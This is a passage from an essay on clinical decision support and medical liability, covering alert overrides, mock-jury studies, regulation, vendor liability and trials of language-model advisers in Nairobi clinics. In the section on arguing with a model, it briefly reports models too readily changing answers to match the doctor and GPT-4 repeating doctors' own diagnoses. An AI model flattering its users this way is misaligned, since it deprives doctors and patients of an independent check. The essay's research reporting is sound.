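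Ridgely and Greenberg also cite two Louisiana cases in which courts faulted doctors for not considering warnings in a standard drug handbook. They reason that a court would be even more likely to find against a doctor who had seen the warning on a screen while prescribing. However, many doctors who override an alert have a good reason, and they can still argue that the decision was reasonable.

Ridgely and Greenberg conclude that a doctor who follows wrong advice from decision support can't use that as a defence to a negligence claim, because courts would expect trained doctors to use their own judgement. A doctor interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) had testified in a case where another physician consulted a colleague, departed from professional guidelines and was liable for the patient's injury. The interviewee thought that departing from guidelines because of a computer's recommendation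 would carry the same risk.

The expectation that doctors will catch the software's errors fits poorly with the research on automation bias. Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was wrong. If the standard is what a typical doctor would do, a defence lawyer could argue that the software would have misled a typical doctor too. A court that instead assumes prudent doctors catch these errors may be holding the defendant to a standard that few doctors meet.

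Doctors who rightly reject wrong advice usually face no claim, because no patient was injured. But if the patient has a bad outcome for some other reason, the patient's lawyer can cite the rejected advice, and the doctor will have to explain why it was wrong.

### The log as evidence

A paper chart shows what a doctor prescribed, but an alert log can also show what warning the doctor received and when. In Relias Media's *Did you override an EMR's alert?*, John Davenport, a doctor and lawyer who manages legal risk for a health plan, tells doctors to expect a question at trial that begins "Isn't it true that your computer record warned you".

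Pharmacists face the same problem. *Overriding a Computer Alert Leads to Liability* (Fink, 2009) describes a patient who refilled a prescription for the painkiller tramadol and came back the next day with one for methadone, another opioid. The pharmacist ignored the computer's interaction warning, and the patient died of an overdose. In a case described by Pharmacy Times, the plaintiff's lawyers pointed to a pharmacist's "apparently cavalier" override to seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The defence replied that no court in that jurisdiction had supported punitive damages for pharmacy malpractice.

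One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation could affect their liability.

A recorded reason for overriding an alert can help a doctor, but only if it is true. In the Boston study, only about a third of patients got the monitoring that their doctors had promised when overriding an alert. If one of the others had bled, the doctor would arguably have been worse off than if they had given no reason, because the log would have shown that they knew monitoring was necessary and the chart would have shown that nobody did it.

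A patient could also use the log against the hospital. Ridgely and Greenberg explain that US hospitals have their own duties to patients, including maintaining safe equipment and adopting adequate policies. To win on this basis, a patient must show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the flaw that caused the injury. A hospital whose records show that doctors dismiss 95% of its alerts would have trouble claiming it didn't know the alerts weren't working.

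### Defensive alerting

In *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (2011), Greenberg and Ridgely argued that too many warnings could increase doctors' malpractice risk. In a longer 2012 article, they explained how fear of lawsuits could lead to too many warnings.

Lawyers tell software vendors that a patient could sue them over a drug interaction missing from their list, so vendors include almost everything. They also often use contracts to stop hospitals from changing the severity level of each warning. Doctors see so many warnings that they stop reading them. When a patient is injured, the log records that the doctor dismissed a relevant alert, but not that it appeared among hundreds of useless ones. This practice protects vendors, but it increases doctors' legal risk and leaves patients less protected.

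In *Addressing Liability and Clinical Decision Support* (Daniel, 2012), a US health official says that contracts commonly shift liability from the vendor to the users. Vendors can still have reason to fear lawsuits, because a contract with a hospital doesn't stop a patient from suing the vendor. Shifting liability may also reduce the vendor's incentive to fix bad alerts. A missing warning could lead to a lawsuit that names the vendor, while unnecessary warnings mostly burden doctors.

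Ridgely and Greenberg found almost no cases to justify the fear of liability. They searched a national database of verdicts and settlements for drug interactions and got 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors. A second database had none. By comparison, a search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000 results. When they also searched for decision support, guidelines and electronic ordering, they found only two loosely relevant cases. In one, a laboratory computer treated a high test result as an error and didn't report it, and the patient died.

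They also searched for appeal court decisions, which set precedents for later cases, and found none in which a drug interaction alert decided the outcome. The databases may miss many private settlements, and the researchers excluded articles about pharmacists, so claims are probably more common than these searches suggest. Still, vendors seem to have designed their alerts to protect against a kind of lawsuit that hardly anyone had brought.

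A lack of cases doesn't disprove the argument, because people can act on an unjustified fear of liability. Daniel considers the fear itself the policy problem. But the evidence that it caused excessive alerts consists mostly of what people in the industry said about their motives. Doctors also override most alerts in Belgium and Saudi Arabia, where American malpractice law doesn't apply. Hospitals there may buy software or drug lists designed for the American market, but rare dangers and crude rules would produce many false alerts even if nobody ever sued.

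Over-warning might not protect vendors. Ridgely and Greenberg note that a patient could argue that having so many useless warnings is a design defect, and they think it's unclear whether giving more warnings or fewer is riskier for a vendor. They suggest that professional societies agree on a shorter list of important drug interactions, which courts could then treat as part of the standard of care. Daniel agrees that this could help but doubts that the list would be easy to keep up to date, especially as doctors learn more about how genes affect drug interactions.

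### Do jurors want doctors to follow the computer?

Legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice, even when it is better for the patient. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would react.

In one study, about 2,000 US adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

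*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2023 and 2024, with German participants added. They included doctors as well as members of the public, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide the case. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision.

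| Participants | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Unusual advice, accepted | Unusual advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All four groups thought that accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. When the advice was unusual, they did not clearly favor the doctor who rejected it, even though that doctor gave standard care. In 2020, participants rated the doctor who accepted the unusual dose slightly higher.

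These results suggest that the law is less of an obstacle to following AI than scholars had feared. They are less reassuring for anyone who wants doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, because doctors already tend to follow wrong suggestions and may now also have a legal reason to do so. The AI was wrong for the patient in both versions where the doctor accepted its advice.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the samples may have differed in other ways. The 2023 analysis excluded almost half of its American participants, mostly under rules set in advance about incomplete surveys and failed attention checks. The German sample included only 248 doctors, from four university hospitals. The researchers conclude that these doctors, like the American public,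 considered both standard care and the AI's advice. But a simpler rule, that agreeing with the AI is more reasonable, fits the doctors' ratings about equally well.

Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts, and they heard no expert witnesses. In a real trial, an expert would presumably testify in detail about a fivefold dose of chemotherapy. Because every version included an AI system, the experiments can't show whether doctors would be legally safer without one.

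### When the AI saw what the doctor missed

In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, a researcher at Brown University, and colleagues asked participants to judge hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

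Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when the AI had flagged a problem the radiologist had missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. Bernstein told Brown University that a radiologist who misses an abnormality the AI correctly found could be worse off than one who misses it without using AI.

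Jurors may be judging fairly here. If software found the bleed, the bleed was probably visible on the scan, which is some evidence that a careful radiologist should have seen it. That evidence is weaker if the software can detect things people can't, and jurors also need to know how often the software raises false alarms.

Suppose that 50 of a hypothetical 1,000 scans show a bleed. Software with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 45 of them, along with 95 normal scans. A radiologist who read every scan correctly would dismiss about two thirds of the flags. Those correct dismissals would not lead to lawsuits over missed bleeds, so a jury sees only the flag that the radiologist was wrong to dismiss, and may conclude that ignoring the software was reckless.

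Fewer participants sided with the patient when they were told the AI's error rate. This gives hospitals a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to measure how their software performs on their own patients, because a defence lawyer can cite an error rate to the jury only if someone has measured it.

### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 participants, based on the brain bleed case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone with a bleed, and suffers permanent brain damage.

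In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Participants sided with the patient in 74.7% of cases (106 of 142) when there was one reading and 52.9% (74 of 140) when there were two.

The extra reading may have looked more careful, or participants may have credited the radiologist with an independent opinion. The researchers acknowledge that interpreting the scan before seeing the AI's result might be enough alone. They could test this by adding a group in which the radiologist reads the scan twice, both times after seeing the AI's result.

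The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the experiment shows how to reduce liability but not how to protect patients. Hospitals could adopt the routine for legal reasons without finding any more bleeds. In Everett's trial, answering before seeing the AI's analysis did not clearly improve doctors' final scores. Reading every scan twice would also use some of the time AI is supposed to save.

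Doctors can also protect themselves by agreeing with the AI and ordering more tests. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then go through unnecessary follow-up tests and the anxiety that comes with them. This is defensive medicine, and like defensive alerting, it protects one party by burdening another. We can't learn how often it happens from mock-jury experiments, because they measure how jurors might react, not what doctors do.

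### When does software count as advice?

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 defines a category of decision support software that only advises, and exempts it from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals, work from medical information about a patient or similar sources, and support or provide recommendations about care. It can't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, without having to rely mainly on the software.

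A simple drug interaction alert fits this description well because it names both drugs and can link to a reference. Software that analyzes mammograms doesn't fit it, even if the software explains its results well. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also excludes software for urgent decisions because a doctor wouldn't have time to review the reasoning.

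In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software could offer a list of options, but a single specific recommendation generally made it a device. The agency relaxed this in January 2026, announcing in new guidance that it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible in that adding poor alternatives to a good recommendation doesn't make anyone safer, but a single answer is also easier to accept without thinking.

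The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the advice, not on whether doctors do. Most of the students in Lyell's study followed the false drug alerts, although they could easily have checked them. Software can therefore legally count as advice even if its users treat its recommendations as decisions.

The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's risk.

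### Suing the software company

Vendors benefit from selling advice because a doctor stands between their product and the patient. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, American drug companies can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. Ridgely and Greenberg thought it reasonable to assume that makers of decision support would have similar protection.

The alternative is product liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if the company was careful. In 2012 Ridgely and Greenberg reported that no court had yet applied product liability to computer software. They cite an argument that it suits software built into a device such as a pacemaker better than software that helps doctors reach their own conclusions, because people have little chance to intervene when the software is part of the device.

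Patients have tried to sue vendors anyway. *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018) describes a New Jersey woman who died after a doctor prescribed an unusual combination of weight-loss drugs. Her husband sued the doctor and the company that supplied the doctor's software, which had allegedly endorsed the combination. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case involving a death and a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts agree, vendors could limit their liability through a licence term that patients never see.

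Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University analysed more than 800 injury cases involving software, inside and outside health care. They included conventional software because AI had rarely appeared in legal decisions, according to Stanford Medicine. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* concludes that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers. One difficulty is causation, since a patient may have to work out whether the model, the hospital's data or the doctor's use of the output caused the injury.

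The European Union has made such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Patients must show that the software was defective and that the defect injured them, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the patient shows that it is likely. The company also can't pay the patient less because someone else, such as a doctor who missed the error, contributed to the harm.

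This weakens the protection that vendors get from having a doctor make the final decision. But courts will have to decide what makes advice defective. If a model is right about 95% of patients, being wrong about one of them doesn't obviously make it defective.

### Advice for sale

In January 2020, Practice Fusion, an American company that sold electronic health record software, agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. It paid because it had taken money to influence its alerts, not because a patient had sued. The US Department of Justice said the company had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in return for an alert meant to increase opioid prescriptions. Practice Fusion had let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its alerts, decide when they would appear and, in some cases, write the text.

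The doctors who saw the opioid alert still made every prescribing decision, but they didn't know that a drug company had paid for the advice. It would have been safer to routinely ignore the alert. Doctors can check a recommendation against a patient's chart, but the chart doesn't show who influenced the rule behind it.

The case shows that vendors can be liable for corrupt advice even when doctors make the final decision. It doesn't establish that they are liable for honest mistakes, because the government based its case on kickbacks and false claims for public money.

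### Who should pay?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants doctors to bear less of the liability. In November 2026 it called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. When an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors.

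The American Medical Association (AMA) mainly argues that doctors can't check everything. As Bettelheim explains, an AI system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete test results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to verify what information it used. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA doesn't think doctors should have to protect patients from harm caused by AI when so much of the technology's development and use is outside their control.

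Hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring how well the systems perform, since flaws in an opaque system can be hard for a hospital to find. That reasoning is sound for the model's internal workings, but only the hospital has the records that show how the software performs on its own patients. The hospital also chooses which alerts to switch on and how much time doctors have to read them.

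Protecting doctors would leave patients worse off unless someone else became liable. If the law shielded the doctor and a licence agreement shielded the vendor, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) shows how easily blame can shift to the wrong party. In an experiment on other kinds of harm from AI, 199 mock jurors divided fault among the system, the company that deployed it, its user and the victim. About a third assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, those jurors often moved its share to the user or the victim.

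The AMA's proposal is strongest where a hospital requires doctors to use a system they can't check. It is weaker where the doctor had the time and information to notice a mistake, because protecting the doctor from liability would remove one of the few penalties for accepting advice without reading it. Disputes would then center on whether the doctor used the product "as intended", and vendors could write instructions telling doctors to verify every recommendation, however little time they have.

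## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

Doctors lose little by overriding most drug interaction alerts, because most are irrelevant to the patient. Advice from a current language model is usually right, so a doctor who overrode it as often could do far worse than the model alone. The model's advice also reaches the doctor differently than an alert does and takes more work to check.

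### Five differences from an alert

Unlike an alert, a language model usually gives advice only when a doctor asks for it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use one. But clinicians often don't ask. In 2024 Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, added a button to its record system that sent details of the visit to a model and returned advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used it in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. They tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, which is also when they were least likely to suspect a mistake. Clinicians seem to like having a choice. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues,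 2026), ten of 11 emergency and intensive care staff who were shown mock alerts preferred an opt-in design to an opt-out one, although the two versions also differed in wording.

The second difference is how often the advice is right. The first Epic sepsis model was right about 12% of the patients it flagged. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 urgent warnings from a later Penda system and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate.

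Advice can be correct but still leave out something vital. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four specialised medical tools on 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Following the advice exactly risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test.

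A language model's advice also takes more work to check. An interaction alert contains one claim about two drugs, which the doctor can check against the medication list. A language model may return a whole plan, so the doctor has to check each recommendation and then work out what is missing.

A language model can use much more of the record than an interaction rule can, including the clinician's notes. But it receives only what the software sends, which for Penda's button was the current visit, and it doesn't always use that information well. One Penda clinician complained that the later system gave urgent warnings about injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

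A doctor can also argue with a language model, which can respond to an objection or explain its advice. An alert accepts a reason for the override but does nothing with it. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, doctors who used the model made little use of this ability. They averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, and those who sent more messages did not score higher. Arguing can also backfire if the model too readily changes its answer to match the doctor's. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 often repeated the doctor's own diagnoses.

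### A break-even rule

The accuracy of advice determines how good a doctor's judgement must be to improve on it. Suppose the adviser answers a yes-or-no question, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly. The advice is right with probability *a*. The user accepts right advice with probability *r* and rejects wrong advice with probability *s*. (In the earlier notation, *r* is *g* and *s* is 1 − *b*.) With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one, so

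joint accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*

The adviser alone has an accuracy of *a*. The user improves on this if *ar* + (1 − *a*)*s* is greater than *a*, which rearranges to

*s* / (1 − *r*) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The left side is how many times more likely the user is to reject wrong advice than correct advice. The right side is how many correct answers the adviser gives for each wrong one.

For *a* = 0.12, as with the sepsis model, the threshold is 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.14. For *a* = 0.9, it is 9. The table applies these thresholds to five imaginary doctors.

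| Doctor | *r* | *s* | Accuracy if *a* = 0.12 | Accuracy if *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 12% | 90% |
| Overrides everything | 0 | 1 | 88% | 10% |
| Overrides 80% at random | 0.2 | 0.8 | 73% | 26% |
| Judges advice fairly well | 0.8 | 0.6 | 62% | 78% |
| Judges advice very well | 0.95 | 0.6 | 64% | 92% |

When *a* is 0.12, a doctor who overrides at random easily improves on the software, because the ratio for random overriding is 1, and one who overrides everything does better still. When *a* is 0.9, both habits do much worse than the software. A doctor who rejects more than one in nine pieces of right advice will then do worse than the adviser even if they catch every error.

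If rejecting right advice does *k* times as much harm as accepting wrong advice, the threshold becomes *k* × *a* / (1 − *a*). Missing sepsis is usually worse than ordering unnecessary tests. If it is more than about seven times worse, the threshold for the sepsis model rises above 1, and ignoring every alert does more harm than acting on every one.

A doctor can be less accurate than the adviser and still benefit from it. A doctor who is right 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a 90% accurate adviser has improved a lot, but would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

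### Doctors who had a strong adviser

An early trial suggested that doctors gained little from a model that outscored them. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors didn't save much time either. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, they took 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could also be chance.

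These scores come from a marking scheme. Doctors earned points for the diagnoses they considered, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. GPT-4's 92% isn't the share of patients it diagnosed correctly, so it can't be used as *a* in the break-even rule. A model that writes out all its reasoning may also earn points that a busy doctor loses by leaving some reasoning out.

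A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, found a clearer benefit. Ninety-two doctors answered questions about how to manage five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. Each of 101 American doctors wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. They did better when they could use AI, and the gap was wider between doctors who actually used it and those who didn't. But they still scored below the best models working alone, and they often left out GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice, so the doctors were contributing something the model had missed.

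The grading may exaggerate how much the doctors left out. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without writing down.

### What citations do

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions, so its results can be tested against the break-even rule. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

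The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so accepting every answer would have gained the doctors about another five percentage points. They ended with the right answer in 577 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (*r* ≈ 0.90) and in 31 of the 92 where it was wrong (*s* ≈ 0.34). They were thus about three times as likely to go against wrong advice as right advice, but they needed to be more than seven times as likely to do better than accepting every answer.

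It doesn't follow that doctors should always defer to such a system, because CORA's underlying model could have seen these published exam questions in training. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, it scored 62% with retrieved passages. At that accuracy the threshold is only about 1.6, so doctors who judged its advice as well as these doctors did would improve on it. But they might judge it less well, because advice on harder questions is also harder to check.

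The citations made the doctors more willing to change their minds, whether CORA was right or wrong. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched in 77% of cases if at least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 34% if none did. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor abandoned the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support and 2 of 25 without it.

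Chanda and colleagues consider this a safety risk, but the doctors had good reason to give the citations weight. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors thought a passage supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. These figures give thresholds of about 13 and 2, so the doctors should have been much more reluctant to disagree when the citations looked good. But the errors that remain are then the most convincing ones. The experiment also can't show that the citations made the doctors switch, because the researchers didn't vary the citations independently of the answers.

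### Penda's first version

Written cases can't show what happens when a clinician has a patient waiting. The best evidence for that comes from Penda. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who isn't a doctor but has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda had already tried rule-based reminders in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, the reminders and other efforts to improve quality raised the share of care that followed guidelines from 40% to over 90%, but the reminders covered only some common conditions.

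Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used the advice button. The clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of visits. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 67 of these (58%). By contrast, the advice led to a full or partial fix in only 118 (22%) of the 547 visits where the clinician's first notes raised a safety concern.

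Inertia is a more likely explanation for these figures than clinicians being worse than a coin toss at judging the advice. Agweyu and colleagues audited the recommendations that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns and found that most were omissions, such as approving a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician who ignored the model in such a case would still count as having adopted harmful advice, and one who ignored a useful correction would count as having rejected good advice, so doing nothing makes both figures look worse. The audit covered only the 37 major concerns, so this explanation may not apply to all the minor ones.

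### Graded alerts in the background

Clinicians no longer had to ask for advice in Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025 and described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Whenever a clinician finished a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sent the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returned a colour. Green meant no concerns, yellow put a bell on the screen that the clinician could ignore, and red opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician could then change the plan or leave it alone.

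Penda spent much of its effort on preventing unnecessary alerts. Early tests produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so staff relaxed the standard. They also told the model which tests the clinics couldn't perform. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which could set off another red alert. Penda also had to decide when to run the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often told the patient the plan and found it awkward to take back.

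Penda randomly gave the system to about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The model ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered almost 40,000 visits over 11 weeks. Independent doctors then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the system.

In the main part of the study, clinicians with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These are large effects for decision support, but pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. The doctors also judged care from the notes, which were longer when clinicians had the alerts, so better note-taking may explain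 some of the improvement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The system made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with alerts and 13.0 without, and the difference was largest in visits where the model ran most often.

### Did alert fatigue return?

Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved. At the start, it was between 35% and 40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't, so showing the alerts was making little difference. Penda then began coaching clinicians and telling each one how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

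Clinicians also began to set off fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any section was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with alerts, but not in the other group. Clinicians may have learned to avoid the mistakes, or just learned what to write to satisfy the model, both of which are quite different from learning to click past the alerts.

This is good evidence that clinicians don't inevitably start ignoring frequent alerts within three months. It doesn't show that accurate advice is enough to prevent fatigue, because the improvement came while managers were watching and coaching. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first but slipped back towards the end, and some clinicians complained of alert fatigue in a survey. Tracking unresolved alerts also can't show whether clinicians were right to leave them.

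The colours were informative, but a green tick did not mean that the care was free of errors. Doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%.

### The randomised trial

In the first study, Penda's patients did not report feeling significantly better. In a later trial, from April to July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the alerts and followed their patients for two weeks. Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the alerts and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

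After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the alerts, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the patients in the alert group and 9% of the others. If some clinics have sicker patients or record more failures, the raw rates will be misleading. But the trial can't establish that patients benefited, because the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions and neither shows a clear difference between the groups.

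The study was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for the alerts to halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the records of clinicians who had the alerts. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so reviewers may sometimes have been rating the model's writing. The researchers found no improvement in several more specific measures, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure.

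In the 1,000 visits with reviewed red alerts, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They rejected this advice outright far less often than doctors override drug interaction alerts. But reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of visits. Many of these must have been visits where the clinician followed only part of the advice.

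By the break-even rule, this is too much disagreement with an adviser that is right 92% of the time. But advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being worth a patient's time or money. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she found the advice helpful about half the time and the rest seldom wrong. If only helpful advice counts as right, *a* is about 0.5 and the threshold is 1, so it would be reasonable to ignore much of the advice. Njeri also said the system prompted her to check the heart of a baby with a stuffy nose. She heard a murmur, and a specialist diagnosed a heart defect.

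Clinicians in the trial had no incentives to follow the alerts, so it is a better guide to ordinary use than the earlier study. But Agweyu and colleagues do not report whether clinicians' responses changed over the three months, so we can't tell from the trial whether fatigue returns once the coaching stops.

### Signing what the software has drafted

Penda's clinicians still had to change the plan themselves, and much of the good advice was wasted through inertia. If the software instead drafts an order for signature, a doctor who signs without reading accepts the advice, whereas a doctor who clicks past an alert without reading rejects it. The same inertia would then lead doctors to accept more of both the good and the bad advice, raising *r* and lowering *s*.

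Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model drafts 1,000 orders and 950 are right. A doctor reviews them all, corrects 20 of the 50 wrong orders and wrongly changes ten of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, so the review is useful, especially because a wrong order usually does more harm than an unnecessary change. But 30 of the model's wrong orders still go out with a doctor's signature.

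Good drafts also make careful review less rewarding. If each check takes a minute, this doctor spends 50 minutes checking for every error caught. If the model improves to 99% accuracy and the doctor still catches 40% of its errors, each error caught takes more than four hours of checking. A busy doctor would have good reason to hurry, and whoever sets the doctor's workload might reduce the time allowed for checking.

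Omissions are especially hard to catch when reviewing a draft. A doctor can check the dose on a drafted prescription, but nothing in the draft shows that a blood test should have accompanied it. If language models' most serious errors are mainly omissions, as Wu and colleagues found, the doctor has to read the draft carefully and also work out independently what the patient needs, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

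Liu and Liu propose reducing a system's authority when the conditions for its safe use no longer hold, but a hospital would need some way to tell when this has happened. The rate at which doctors edit drafts is as ambiguous as an override rate. No published trial seems to measure how many errors clinicians catch in orders drafted by a language model. Hospitals could measure this safely by mixing deliberate errors and omissions into drafts for fictional patients and giving doctors no more review time than they have on an ordinary day.

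## Do the findings hold outside medicine?

Airline pilots, judges and child protection workers also take advice from computers. Researchers have measured how each group responds, which helps to separate the general problems of computer advice from those specific to hospitals.

### Advice in the cockpit

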